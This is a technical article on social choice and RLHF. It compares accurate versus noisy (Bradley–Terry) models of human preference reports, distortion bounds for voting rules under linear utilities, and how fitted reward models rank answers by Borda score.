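# Accurate Rankings or Noisy Choices: What to Assume About Human Preference Reports When Aggregating Them for AI Alignment

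## What a preference report tells an aggregation rule

Preference aggregation is the task of turning many people's judgements about a set of options into one collective choice. Elections do this with ballots. Companies that build language models also do it, though they rarely call it voting. They ask people which of two answers is better and train one model on all the replies. Because people disagree about answers, some rule in the training determines how much each judgement counts.

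Which aggregation rules work well depends on how people's judgements relate to their preferences. Someone who picks answer A over answer B may be reporting their preference exactly, or they may be choosing with some randomness, picking the answer they like better more reliably the more strongly they prefer it. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) assumes exact reports, while *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes partly random choices. Both papers study how much average satisfaction a rule can guarantee, and much of the difference between their results comes from this assumption.

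### How comparisons train a model

The usual data are pairwise comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two candidate responses and marks the better one. The standard way to use these marks is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes it roughly as follows.

Developers use a large set of comparisons to fit a reward model, a function r that gives every response a score. They assume that response y beats response y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function, and choose the scores that make the recorded comparisons most likely. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which is the model before this training. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL)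 divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

Each response gets one score, shared by all annotators. If half the annotators like blunt answers and half like gentle ones, the fitted model treats the split as random error around a common opinion. Gölz and colleagues describe the result as the utility function of a "mythical" user, whose tastes best explain comparisons that came from many different people. The individual reports are also incomplete, since standard RLHF typically collects only which response a person prefers, with no direct measure of how strongly (*ResponseRank*, 2025).

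### Utility, and two assumptions about reports

To measure what a rule loses by this, we need a quantity behind the reports. Let u(x) be a person's utility for option x, a number for how much they value it. The gap u(x) − u(y) is the intensity of their preference for x over y, and an option's average utility is the mean of u(x) over the whole population. Making average utility the goal assumes that people have such numbers, that one person's numbers are comparable with another's, and that the sum is the right thing to maximise. Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2015) state these assumptions in *Optimal social choice functions* and concede that they fail in some settings. Both alignment papers still use average utility as their measure.

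If ordinal reports are accurate, a person who reports preferring x to y always has higher utility for x than for y. A utility gap of 0.01 produces the same report as a gap of 0.9.

Under the assumption of probabilistic reports, the outcome is partly random. Gölz and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person picks x over y with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(x) − u(y)))).

When two options have equal utility, a person picks each with probability one half. As the gap grows, the probability of picking the better one rises towards 1. The parameter β sets how strongly the choice depends on that gap. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person choosing between the best and worst possible options picks the worst 1% of the time. Then β = ln(99) ≈ 4.6, the value Gölz and colleagues use as an illustration. As β grows without limit, the errors vanish and the reports become accurate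 ordinal comparisons.

This formula has the same form as the one in the reward model, so the two are easy to confuse. The reward model applies it once to the whole population, which treats disagreement between people as noise. Gölz and colleagues apply it to each person separately, so that people disagree because their utilities really differ, and there is noise only in each person's own choices.

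A shared β means that a given gap in utility produces the same error rate in every annotator. Where this assumption fails, a careless annotator produces the same data as one who barely cares which answer wins.

Ge and colleagues call their reports "truthful", meaning that the ranking matches the utilities. Elsewhere in the field, the word concerns incentives. *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, 2013) applies it to voting mechanisms in which a voter has nothing to gain by misreporting. Assuming that reports are accurate rankings or noisy choices doesn't settle whether people have reasons to lie. The Bradley–Terry model, for example, assumes that people make mistakes, but not that they try to mislead anyone.

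### Sixty per cent against forty

Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B by a small gap, with utilities of 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B. The other 40% prefer B by a large gap, with utilities of 0.05 for A and 0.95 for B. The average utility of A is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.35. The average utility of B is 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.65, which is 0.30 higher.

With accurate reports, A gets 60% of the votes and wins. It would get the same 60% if the majority cared a lot and the minority hardly at all. Asking each person again would not show how much they care, because they would give the same answer every time.

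With Bradley–Terry reports and β = 4.6, each member of the majority has a gap of 0.1 in favor of A and picks A with probability σ(0.46) ≈ 0.613. Each member of the minority has a gap of 0.9 in favor of B and picks A with probability σ(−4.14) ≈ 0.016. A's win rate, its share of all comparisons with B, therefore drops from 60% to 0.6 × 0.613 + 0.4 × 0.016 ≈ 37.4%, and B wins.

The majority's mistakes account for nearly all of this. People who barely prefer A pick B almost four times in ten, while people who strongly prefer B almost never pick A. A person's pull is the distance between their choice probability and one half. It is 0.113 towards A for a majority member and 0.484 towards B for a minority member, about 4.3 times as large. If reports were accurate, both would be exactly 0.5.

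The ratio of the actual gaps, however, is 9 to 1. The logistic curve flattens out, so the comparisons understate strong preferences relative to weak ones, and how badly they do so depends on β:

| β | Majority members picking A | Minority members picking A | Win rate of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 28.9% | 43.1% |
| 4.6 | 61.3% | 1.6% | 37.4% |
| 10 | 73.1% | under 0.1% | 43.9% |
| 16.1 | 83.3% | under 0.1% | 50.0% |
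| 50 | 99.3% | under 0.1% | 59.6% |
| accurate reports | 100% | 0% | 60% |

Above β ≈ 16, the majority makes too few mistakes for the minority's strength of feeling to change the outcome. Noise can also fail to reveal the better option at β = 4.6. If the 60% prefer A by 0.4 and the 40% prefer B by 0.8, B is better on average by 0.08, but A wins about 53% of comparisons. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) states the general problem. Single comparisons from many people reveal whether the average of σ(β × gap) exceeds one half, but the goal depends on the average gap, and the two can favor different options. Halpern and colleagues add that, for any non-linear response curve, two populations can produce identical win rates but differ in average utility.

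If the curve were a straight line, the problem would disappear. *Voting Almost Maximizes Social Welfare Despite Limited Communication* (Caragiannis and Procaccia, 2010) studies such a case, with cooperating software agents instead of people. Each agent's utilities add up to 1, and it votes for a single option at random, with probability equal to its utility for that option. The expected number of votes for an option therefore equals its total utility. With many more agents than options, the winner is almost as good as the best option, and no deterministic way of turning utilities into single votes does nearly as well in the worst case.

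Repetition would also solve this problem. If one person compared A and B many times with independent errors and picked A with frequency p, we could estimate their gap as ln(p/(1 − p))/β. Real datasets have far too few votes per person for that. Aiyer and Shao cite an early dataset from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare the answers of two anonymous models. It has 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three per user. An aggregation rule therefore mostly has to use the pooled win rates.

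### Distortion, the price of missing intensity

Distortion measures how much average utility an aggregation rule can lose because it uses only rankings. It is the average utility of the best option divided by the average utility the rule delivers, in the worst case over all sets of rankings and all utilities that fit them. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that the rule may deliver only a third of the achievable average utility. Research on distortion began in 2006, and *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) surveys its first fifteen years.

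The definition needs some limit on utilities. Without one, a single voter's utility for an option could be a million times everyone else's combined, and that option would be the best choice even if all the other voters ranked it last. Ge and colleagues note that without any assumptions, every deterministic rule has unbounded distortion, and that with many voters, no randomised rule can do better than ignoring the ballots and drawing an option uniformly at random. The most common limit is the unit-sum assumption, under which each person's utilities are non-negative and add up to 1. Boutilier and colleagues interpret this as giving everyone an equal pool of "utility points". That makes the assumption partly an ethical choice about how much each person's feelings count, as well as a technical convenience.

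The 60/40 example can illustrate the reasoning because its utilities already satisfy the unit-sum assumption. Accurate reports give the rule only the 60/40 split. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) proved that there is always a worst case in which each person divides their utility equally among their top few options and gives the rest zero. With two options, each person in that worst case is either indifferent or gives all their utility to one option.

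Suppose the rule picks A. At worst, A's supporters are indifferent and B's are committed, which gives A an average of 0.3 against 0.7 for B, a ratio of about 2.3. If the rule picks B, the worst case is 0.2 against 0.8, a ratio of 4. So A is the safer choice for a rule that only has the ranking, even though B was the better option in the example. A lottery is safer still. If the rule picks A with probability 0.57 and B otherwise, neither worst case costs more than a factor of about 1.5. (The randomness here belongs to the rule. The reports remain exact.)

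The losses grow with the number of options, m. For deterministic rules under unit-sum utilities, the best possible distortion is of order m². The upper bound comes from plurality, which elects the option that the most people rank first. At least 1/m of people rank the winner first, and each of them gives it at least 1/m of their utility, so its average utility is at least 1/m². No option can average more than 1, so the distortion is at most m².

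Caragiannis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Subset Selection Via Implicit Utilitarian Voting*, proved that no deterministic rule can beat this order. Anshelevich and colleagues sketch an instance that shows why. In it, m − 2 options split the first places evenly, and each of the two remaining options comes second on half the ballots. If the rule elects one of the first-place options, its few supporters may value all options equally and everyone else may give it zero, for an average of 1/(m(m − 2)). The voters who rank one of the other two options second may value it as highly as their favourite, which gives it an average of about 1/4. With ten options, the second average is about 20 times the first. Electing one of the second-place options doesn't avoid the problem, since the voters who rank it second may place all their value on their first choice and none on it.

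Randomised rules do better, but they also face a limit, of order √m. Boutilier and colleagues prove this by dividing the voters into √m equal groups, each with a different favourite. Whatever lottery the rule uses, at least one group's favourite gets a probability of 1/√m or less. That group may care only about its favourite, while everyone else is indifferent among all m options. With 100 options, and so ten groups, that group's favourite has an average utility of about 0.109 and the lottery delivers at most 0.019, a ratio of almost 6. The rankings would be the same whichever group cared. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) gave the first rule that attains order √m, which settled the question up to a constant factor.

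The result for the Borda rule looks the most alarming for AI, because under idealised conditions a fitted reward model orders responses exactly as Borda does. Borda ranks options by their average win rate against the others, and with accurate reports its distortion is unbounded. In one example with four options, half the voters rank them A, C, D, B and half rank them B, C, D, A. C ties with A and B and beats D on every ballot, so its average win rate is 67%, while A and B average 50%. Borda therefore elects C, which nobody ranks first. If every voter cares only about their first choice, C is worth nothing to anyone, while A or B would have been worth 0.5 on average. Caragiannis and colleagues show that distortion can be unbounded whenever a rule elects an option that no voter ranks first.

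Worst-case distortion is a poor guide to a rule's typical performance. Boutilier and colleagues also proved that Borda, whose distortion is unbounded, gives the highest expected total utility of any rule that uses only rankings if each person's utility for each option is drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Gölz and colleagues regard the classical distortion figures as unreasonably pessimistic and point out that the theory favours plurality, which voting specialists widely disregard.

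### Two modelling goals

A language model's option set contains every response it might write, so a guarantee that weakens as the number of options, m, grows is almost useless for language models. Both alignment papers aim to remove m from the bounds.

Ge and colleagues assume that reports are accurate and that utilities are linear in a fixed list of features, so their bounds depend on the number of features. Gölz and colleagues require only that utilities lie between 0 and 1. They use the noise in the reports to recover some of the missing information about preference strength, and their bounds depend on β. Ge and colleagues describe the difference as one of modelling goals. They aim for "robustness under accurate ordinal preference reporting", and they say Gölz and colleagues look for insight under probabilistic reporting with "minimal utility structure assumptions". Neither group tries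 to show that annotators behave as it assumes.

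## Accurate rankings when utilities are linear

A rule that uses only accurate rankings can have a stronger guarantee only if we restrict the utilities people may have. Ge and colleagues assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of d features, and their best guarantee grows with √d.

### The model

Each option c is a list of d non-negative numbers, one for each feature, that add up to 1. Each voter v is a list of the same kind, giving the weight that person puts on each feature. The voter's utility for the option is the inner product v·c = v₁c₁ + … + v_d c_d, which lies between 0 and 1. For example, if the features are brevity, warmth and detail, a person with weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) values a response with features (0.5, 0.5, 0) at 0.35 + 0.1 = 0.45.

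Voters rank the options by these utilities without error. The rule has access to the rankings and, in the main version of the model, the options' feature vectors, but it never has access to the voters' weights.

Ge and colleagues also require every voter to lie in the cone of the options, meaning that the voter's vector is a non-negative combination of option vectors. Because the entries of each vector sum to 1, each voter's vector is a weighted average of option vectors. The condition excludes a person who cares only about a feature that no option has, and who would therefore value every option at zero. If the options are d pure ones, each consisting of a single feature, a voter's utilities are their weights, which add up to 1. This is the classical unit-sum model with m = d, so the linear model includes it as a special case, and its lower bounds also apply to the linear model.

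The vectors need a fixed total for the same reason that classical utilities need a limit. In the paper's example, all voters but one prefer option 1 to option 2. If option 2 could have an unlimited amount of the one feature the remaining voter cares about, that voter's utility could outweigh everyone else's. The vectors must also be non-negative because distortion is a ratio, which stops making sense if the average utility in the denominator can be zero or negative.

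### What linearity replaces

Even when utilities are linear, rankings don't reveal how strongly people feel. A voter who puts equal weight on every feature values every option at 1/d, because each option's features add up to 1. If any other voter's weights move halfway towards equal weights, the utility gap between any two options halves, but the ranking stays the same. So even a ranking of infinitely many options wouldn't distinguish a voter with the original weights from one with the new weights, as long as both satisfy the cone condition.

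Linearity limits the damage by guaranteeing that a voter's favourite option is worth at least 1/d to them, however many options there are. With unit-sum utilities and a thousand options, the favourite may be worth only 0.001. The bound holds because the voter's vector v is a weighted average of the option vectors. If we draw an option using those weights as probabilities, the voter's expected utility is v·v. This is at least 1/d, because the squares of d numbers that add up to 1 sum to at least 1/d. The favourite must be worth at least as much as this average.

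The proofs use floors of this kind, together with the ceiling of 1, in place of information about intensity. Ge and colleagues conclude in their conference slides that, with such structure, the bounds depend more on the complexity of the embeddings (the feature vectors) than on the number of candidates.

Assuming linear utilities handles duplicates better than the unit-sum assumption does, which matters because a language model can word the same answer in many ways. Suppose someone adds a copy of an answer with one word changed. Under the unit-sum assumption, a person who could give the original answer their whole utility must now share it with the copy, so the copy changes the utilities people may have for the original options. Any bound that grows with m also gets worse. With linear utilities, the copy has the same feature vector as the original, so it leaves both the possible utilities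 and d unchanged.

A badly chosen rule can still mishandle copies. Plurality has a distortion of order d × min(m, n) in this model, where n is the number of voters. Suppose 998 of 1,000 voters care only about feature 1, and each of them ranks a different copy of the pure feature-1 option first. The other two voters favour an option that has none of feature 1 and equal amounts of everything else. That option wins with two votes. With d = 16, its average utility is about 7,500 times lower than that of any of the copies. (The extended version of the paper prints a slightly different example, in which the winner has equal amounts of all features. Every voter then values it at 1/d, so the loss is only a factor of about d. Removing feature 1 from the winner restores the claimed result.)

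The harmonic rule also fails, although it is close to optimal among randomised rules for unit-sum utilities. Under this rule, each voter's kth choice gets 1/k points. Half the time the rule picks an option uniformly at random, and otherwise it picks one with probability proportional to its total points. Suppose everyone ranks the same good option first and the other 999 options are copies of a worthless one. The rule picks the good option about 7% of the time, and adding more copies pushes that probability towards zero.

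### Shortlisting one option per feature

Maximum coordinate plurality prevents this vote-splitting by first shortlisting, for each feature, the option that has the most of that feature. This leaves at most d options, and a plurality vote then decides among them.

The rule's distortion is at most d³ because its winner has an average utility of at least 1/d³ and no option can average more than 1. A voter's d weights add up to 1, so at least one feature has a weight of 1/d or more. The voter's weights are a weighted average of the options' feature values, so some option has at least 1/d of that feature, and the option shortlisted for that feature has at least as much. The voter therefore values this shortlisted option at 1/d² or more. The winner is the shortlist favourite of at least 1/d of the voters, so its average utility is at least 1/d³.

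With d = 16 features, d³ is 4,096. The classical lower bound also applies here, so no deterministic rule can do better than order d². In the instance that proves this bound, every deterministic rule falls short of the optimum by a factor of more than 50 when d = 16. Nobody has closed the gap between d² and d³.

### A lottery that ignores the votes

Randomisation helps a lot here, even without any information from voters. If some option had 1/d of every feature, every voter would value it at 1/d, and electing it would give a distortion of at most d. Usually no such option exists and no lottery over the options averages out to one, so the uniform projection rule chooses a lottery that comes as close as possible.

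Let x be the expected feature vector of a lottery, meaning the average of the option vectors weighted by their probabilities. The rule chooses the lottery that makes ln x₁ + … + ln x_d as large as possible, which is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the equal-weights vector to x. Now take any voter v. Because v is a weighted average of options, the rule could have moved x slightly towards v. It chose the best x already, so this move can't increase the sum of logarithms:

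Σ (vᵢ − xᵢ)/xᵢ ≤ 0, and therefore Σ vᵢ/xᵢ ≤ d.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

1 = (Σ vᵢ)² ≤ (Σ vᵢ/xᵢ) × (Σ vᵢxᵢ) ≤ d × (v·x).

So each voter's expected utility, v·x, is at least 1/d, and the distortion is at most d. For 16 features, the bound is 16, compared with 4,096 for maximum coordinate plurality.

Neither this argument nor the uniform projection rule uses the voters' rankings, so the lottery would stay the same even if all the voters changed their minds. Suppose there are 16 pure options and every voter cares only about feature 1. The rule gives each option a probability of 1/16, so its distortion is exactly 16, while a plurality vote would have chosen the right option.

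This affects how we should read the aim of "robustness under accurate ordinal preference reporting". The uniform projection rule is immune to lies, mistakes and missing ballots, but only because it discards the ballots. The robustness that Ge and colleagues prove for their other rules means that the guarantee holds however strongly people feel about the options, as long as their rankings are accurate.

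It also shows that a good worst-case bound can be poor evidence that a rule learns from people. The unit-sum literature has the same problem. In *Explainable and Efficient Randomized Voting Rules*, Ebadian, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues found that several simple randomised rules do worse in the worst case than drawing an option uniformly at random. In their simulations, however, randomised rules based on ranking points almost always beat the uniform draw.

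### Combining it with a stable lottery

The rule with the best guarantee uses the votes for half of its decisions. It does so through a stable lottery, an idea from committee elections. The lottery picks a committee of k options at random, and a voter backs a challenger from outside the committee if they prefer it to every member. The lottery is stable if, for every challenger, the expected share of voters who back it is at most 1/k. The committee has to be random because, for some sets of rankings, no single committee meets this standard.

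Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Group Fairness in Committee Selection* that stable lotteries always exist. Ebadian and colleagues give a short version of the proof, which uses a game where one player picks the committee and an opponent picks the challenger. By the minimax theorem, the first player can do as well as if they knew the opponent's probability of picking each challenger. If they knew these probabilities, they could draw each of the k members independently from the same distribution. The challenger and the members would then be k + 1 independent draws from that distribution, so the chance that a given voter likes the challenger best is at most 1/(k + 1).

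Such a committee is useful because a group whose favourites have no chance of winning may be the group that cares most. A stable lottery ensures that large groups usually have something they like on the committee.

The linear stable lottery rule tosses a fair coin. On heads, it draws a committee of √d options from a stable lottery and picks one member at random. On tails, it uses the uniform projection rule. Its distortion is at most 2√d, by the following proof.

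1. Let a be the best option and U its average utility. If a voter doesn't back a against the committee, some member is at least as good as a for them, so the members' utilities add up to at least the voter's utility for a. If a voter does back a, the sum falls short by at most 1.
2. On average, at most 1/√d of the voters back a. The members' average utilities therefore add up to at least U − 1/√d in expectation.
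3. Picking one of the √d members at random delivers 1/√d of this total. If L is the average utility on heads, then √d × L ≥ U − 1/√d.
4. If P is the average utility on tails, then P ≥ 1/d, so √d × P ≥ 1/√d.
5. Adding the two inequalities gives √d × (L + P) ≥ U. The rule delivers (L + P)/2, which is at least U/(2√d).

With 16 features, the committee has four members. Heads gives 4L ≥ U − 0.25 and tails gives 4P ≥ 0.25. Averaging the two, the rule delivers at least U/8. Ebadian and colleagues had already proved the bound 2√m for unit-sum utilities, using a rule that picks an option uniformly at random where Ge and colleagues use the projection.

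No rule can do much better in the worst case, because the classical lower bound of order √m also applies here with m = d. At d = 16, the instance used to prove the bound makes any lottery's expected welfare fall short of the optimum by a factor of at least about 2.7, so the best possible guarantee lies between about 2.7 and 8. For general d, the linear stable lottery's guarantee is within a factor of four of the best possible.

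However, this near-optimal rule can give odd results on easy votes. Suppose again that there are 16 pure options and all voters care only about feature 1. Even if every committee includes their favourite, the rule elects it with probability ½ × ¼ + ½ × 1/16, or about 16%. Ebadian and colleagues mention a repair for their own version that also works here. Whenever every voter prefers one option to another, the second option's probability is moved to the first. The favourite would then win for certain. The repair may do nothing when votes are almost unanimous.

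### When the rule doesn't know the features

The projection needs the options' feature vectors, but a rule without access to them can still use a stable lottery, which depends only on rankings. The pure stable lottery rule draws a committee of 2d options and picks a member at random. The projection argument shows that some lottery has an average utility of at least 1/d, so the best option's average utility U is also at least 1/d. At most 1/(2d) of the voters prefer the best option to every committee member, and this share is no more than U/2. The members' average utilities therefore add up to at least U/2, and a random member's expected utility is at least U/(4d). The rule still needs to know the number of features, d, to set the committee size.

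Random dictatorship elects the favourite of a randomly drawn voter, so it needs only each voter's first choice. Ge and colleagues prove an upper bound of order d³ on its distortion and a lower bound of order d. For the lower bound, they divide the voters into d − 1 equal groups, each of which slightly prefers its own feature to one that all the groups share. With 16 features, each group's favourite has an average utility of 1/30 across all voters, while the shared second choice has an average of ½, which is 15 times higher. A higher lower bound follows from Ebadian and colleagues' work on explainable rules, which proved that random dictatorship has a distortion of order m√m with unit-sum utilities. These utilities are a special case of the linear model with m = d, so the distortion here is at least of order d√d.

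| Rule | What it uses | Proven upper bound | With d = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum coordinate plurality | Rankings and features | d³ | 4,096 |
| Uniform projection | Features only | d | 16 |
| Linear stable lottery | Rankings and features | 2√d | 8 |
| Pure stable lottery | Rankings and the number d | 4d | 64 |
| Random dictatorship | First choices only | 2d³ | 8,192 |

No one yet knows whether a deterministic rule without access to the features can have a bound that depends only on d. Ge and colleagues also give preliminary results for vectors whose squared entries add up to 1. The linear stable lottery again achieves order √d, but their best lower bound is only of order d^(1/4).

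### The best rule for a given set of votes

These bounds are for the worst possible votes. For any particular set of votes, Ge and colleagues find the lottery with the lowest distortion by solving a linear programme, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear.

An option's average utility depends only on the average voter v̄, the mean of all the weight vectors, because the mean of v·c over the voters is v̄·c. A voter who prefers A to B must have weights with v·(A − B) ≥ 0, so a ranking confines the voter to a region. Averaging one point from each voter's region, in every possible way, gives the set F of possible average voters. The programme picks a probability for each option and a number β between 0 and 1, and makes β as large as possible subject to

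x·v̄ ≥ β × (c·v̄) for every option c and every v̄ in F,

where x is again the lottery's expected feature vector. The lowest achievable distortion is then 1/β.

F contains infinitely many average voters, so nobody can write down all the constraints. The algorithm therefore starts with a few constraints and solves for the lottery. Then, for each option c, it solves a smaller programme to find the average voter in F for whom the lottery falls furthest short of β times the utility of c. If there is a shortfall, the algorithm adds the constraint for that average voter and solves again. If there is none for any option, it has found the best lottery.

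In the example where 60% of voters prefer A and 40% prefer B, we can treat A and B as two pure features. Supporters of A put between 0.5 and 1 of their weight on A, and supporters of B put between 0 and 0.5 on it, so the average weight on A lies between 0.3 and 0.8. Only these two extremes matter. Suppose the lottery elects A with probability p. If the average weight on A is 0.3, the lottery delivers 0.7 − 0.4p, while B would deliver 0.7. If it is 0.8, the lottery delivers 0.2 + 0.6p, while A would deliver 0.8. The ratios of what the lottery delivers to what the better option would deliver are equal at p ≈ 0.57, with β ≈ 0.68 and a distortion of about 1.5. This is the lottery that limited the loss to 1.5 in the earlier discussion of distortion.

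A deterministic version computes the worst ratio for each pair of options and elects the option whose worst ratio is smallest. Similar programmes exist for unit-sum utilities. In *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, Ebadian and colleagues reduced these programmes from order n × m² variables and constraints to order n × m.

The number of options, m, still matters here because computing time grows with it. A programme of this kind can handle 25 films but not every response a language model might write. A developer could run it on a shortlist, but the guarantee would then hold only relative to the other options on the shortlist.

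Ge and colleagues also leave the cone condition out of this programme, so the 2√d bound doesn't automatically apply to its results. Their slides list the resulting rule's worst-case distortion as an open question. If the programme included the condition, its lottery would have distortion of at most 2√d, because the linear stable lottery would be one of the options.

### Films and opinions on abortion

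Ge and colleagues tested the rules on two datasets. MovieLens 100K contains 100,000 ratings of about 1,700 films by about 1,000 users. For each value of d, they factorised the ratings into non-negative, normalised vectors for users and films, and drew 20 random samples of 100 voters and 25 films. In the other dataset, 100 people rated five statements about abortion. For this dataset, they reduced text embeddings of the statements to d dimensions with principal component analysis.

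On both datasets, the rules from the linear programme had the lowest distortion, and their lead seemed to grow with the number of features, d. This lead is less impressive because the programme minimises exactly the quantity that the figures plot. More surprisingly, the measured distortion fell as d grew, although the theoretical lower bounds rise. The paper concludes that using rankings in place of utilities becomes "empirically less consequential" with more features.

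The figures don't quite support this. They plot "instance distortion", which the paper defines as a rule's worst-case loss of average utility across all utilities consistent with the votes. An appendix separately reports "empirical distortion", the loss under the utilities fitted to the data. It describes both measures as "largely stable" as n, m and d vary, which is hard to reconcile with a clear fall. It also reports that plurality did surprisingly well on empirical distortion.

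The fall may come from the way the vectors are normalised, in which case it wouldn't show that rankings had become more informative. If adding features spreads everyone's weights more evenly, utilities cluster around 1/d, and the ratio between the best option's utility and any other's moves towards 1. The experiments can't settle whether this explains the fall, because changing d changes the fitted utilities as well as the number of features.

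The samples are also far from the setting that motivates the theory, where options vastly outnumber features. With only five statements or 25 films, even a bound that depends on the number of options, m, would have been fairly small.

### How well the assumptions hold

The features have to capture what people care about, and someone has to supply them. Ge and colleagues describe the embeddings in their experiments only as representative examples. Non-negative weights can represent dislikes if the features include the absence of each trait. If responses have k traits, each measured from 0 to 1, we can list every trait together with its absence and divide all the entries by k so that they add up to 1. A person who dislikes warmth can then put weight on its absence. This doubles the number of features. It also shifts the zero point of people's utilities, which affects distortion because distortion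 is a ratio.

Exact linearity is harder to defend. A linear utility over length and brevity can't represent a preference for medium-length answers, because it is always highest at one of the extremes. Adding a feature for medium length would fix this, and richer embeddings can represent more such preferences. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) justifies linearity this way, assuming that language-model embeddings are rich enough for preferences to be linear in them. But richer embeddings have more dimensions, which weakens the guarantee. At d = 1,024, the bound 2√d is 64, which guarantees less than 2% of the achievable average utility.

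A poor linear fit also matters more as the number of features, d, grows. Uniform projection guarantees everyone a utility of 1/d, which is 0.0625 with 16 features. If true utilities can be 0.05 below their linear approximation, the guarantee falls to 0.0125. With 1,024 features, an error of 0.001 eliminates it.

Companies often collect only one or two comparisons per person, far fewer than a complete ranking requires. The linear programme works with partial rankings because each comparison is a separate constraint, but every missing comparison enlarges the set F and can only worsen the guarantee. Computing the stable lottery requires knowing whether each voter prefers a challenger to a whole committee, which a single comparison rarely shows.

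Ranking errors affect the rules differently. Suppose a share δ of voters submit wrong rankings. In the proof for the linear stable lottery, each of these voters can reduce the committee's total by at most 1, so the rule still guarantees an average utility of at least (U − δ)/(2√d). With 16 features, U = 0.5 and 10% of rankings wrong, the guarantee falls from 0.0625 to 0.05. That would be a mild loss, but few people could rank hundreds of answers without a mistake, so δ may be close to 1. Most mistakes would probably involve answers the person likes almost equally and would do little harm, but the bound allows for a loss of 1 from every wrong ranking.

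The linear programme treats every comparison as certain, so a single mistaken choice of B over A excludes the person's true weights. If they pick A over B, B over C and C over A, the only weights that satisfy all three constraints give the options equal utility, and the programme treats the person as exactly indifferent between them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the same cycle would only suggest that their preferences among the three are weak.

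## Fitting one reward model to accurate comparisons

Fitting a reward model to people's comparisons aggregates their preferences. The fitted model ranks answers as the Borda rule does if it can give every answer any score. But if the scores must come from a formula with limited flexibility, the model can rank one answer below another even though everyone prefers the first.

### The loss and the belief about people

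RLHF uses the Bradley–Terry model as a loss function. The developer chooses the scores r that minimise the sum of ln(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))) over all recorded comparisons, where y is the option that beat z. The developer can minimise this loss without believing that everyone shares one utility function and chooses with Bradley–Terry noise, just as anyone can fit a least-squares line to data whose errors aren't normally distributed.

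With only two options, if y beats z in a share p of the comparisons, the loss is smallest when r(y) − r(z) = ln(p/(1 − p)). In the 60/40 example, accurate reports give A a win rate of 60%, so A's fitted score is 0.41 above B's. Bradley–Terry reports with β = 4.6 give A a win rate of 37.4%, so B's score is 0.51 above A's. The loss depends only on the share of wins, so it would be the same whether 60% of people always picked A or everyone picked A 60% of the time.

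When only two options are compared, the one that wins more comparisons always gets the higher score. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) stress in *Differential Voting* that this isn't guaranteed for larger sets of options.

### Why the fit ranks by Borda score

Suppose a developer draws both answers in each comparison independently from a distribution D, has enough data to know every win rate P(y beats z), and can give each answer any score. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to r(y) is proportional to

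Σ D(z) × [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y beats z)],

where the sum runs over all answers z. At the minimum this is zero, so

Σ D(z) × P(y beats z) = Σ D(z) × σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The left side is y's Borda score, its average win rate against answers drawn from D. The right side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

The proof does not depend on what produced the win rates. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to Ernst Zermelo, who derived it under the Bradley–Terry model. They credit the general result to Anderson and colleagues (2009), and Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) restated it for RLHF.

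*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the consequence with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Across all pairwise comparisons, red wins 7 times, blue 6 and green 2. The fitted scores are 0.31 for red, 0 for blue and −1.24 for green. The model therefore predicts that red beats blue 58% of the time, although only 40% of these people prefer red to blue. Everyone prefers red to green, which raises red's score above blue's.

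The result therefore depends on how often green appears, even though the five people and their rankings stay the same. Red comes first if more than a fifth of the sampled answers are green, and blue comes first if fewer are. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also points out that the fitted reward depends on which comparisons the dataset contains.

Adding near-copies of an answer can change the result in the same way. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues, who weight each answer by the share of the response space that lies closest to it, so near-copies split their weight. The developer still has to decide how to measure closeness.

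### Taking the majority label first

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Every win rate then becomes 0 or 1, and an answer's Borda score becomes the share of its pairwise contests that it wins. Ranking by this number is the Copeland rule. In the colour example, blue wins two contests, red wins one and green wins none, so blue comes first. (These labels contain no disagreement, so the fitted scores grow without limit, but the loss approaches zero only if they put all three pairs in this order.)

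Majority labels discard the vote shares. Red's 5–0 win over green counts the same as blue's 3–2 win over red.

An and colleagues propose a smooth loss intended to approximate Copeland without this extra step. They prove that it favours the majority's choice in an isolated pair, but the ordinary loss does too. Their other limit result counts an answer's wins under the fitted rewards, so it doesn't show that those rewards follow the population's Copeland ranking.

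### Axioms as a goal

Instead of bounding distortion, one can require that the final ranking satisfy certain axioms, which refer only to who prefers what. Three of them matter here:

- **Unanimity**, also called Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers y to z, then y gets the higher reward.
- **Pairwise majority consistency**: if the majority's choices on all pairs fit together into one ranking, the rewards reproduce that ranking.
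- **Condorcet consistency**: if one answer beats every other by majority, it comes first.

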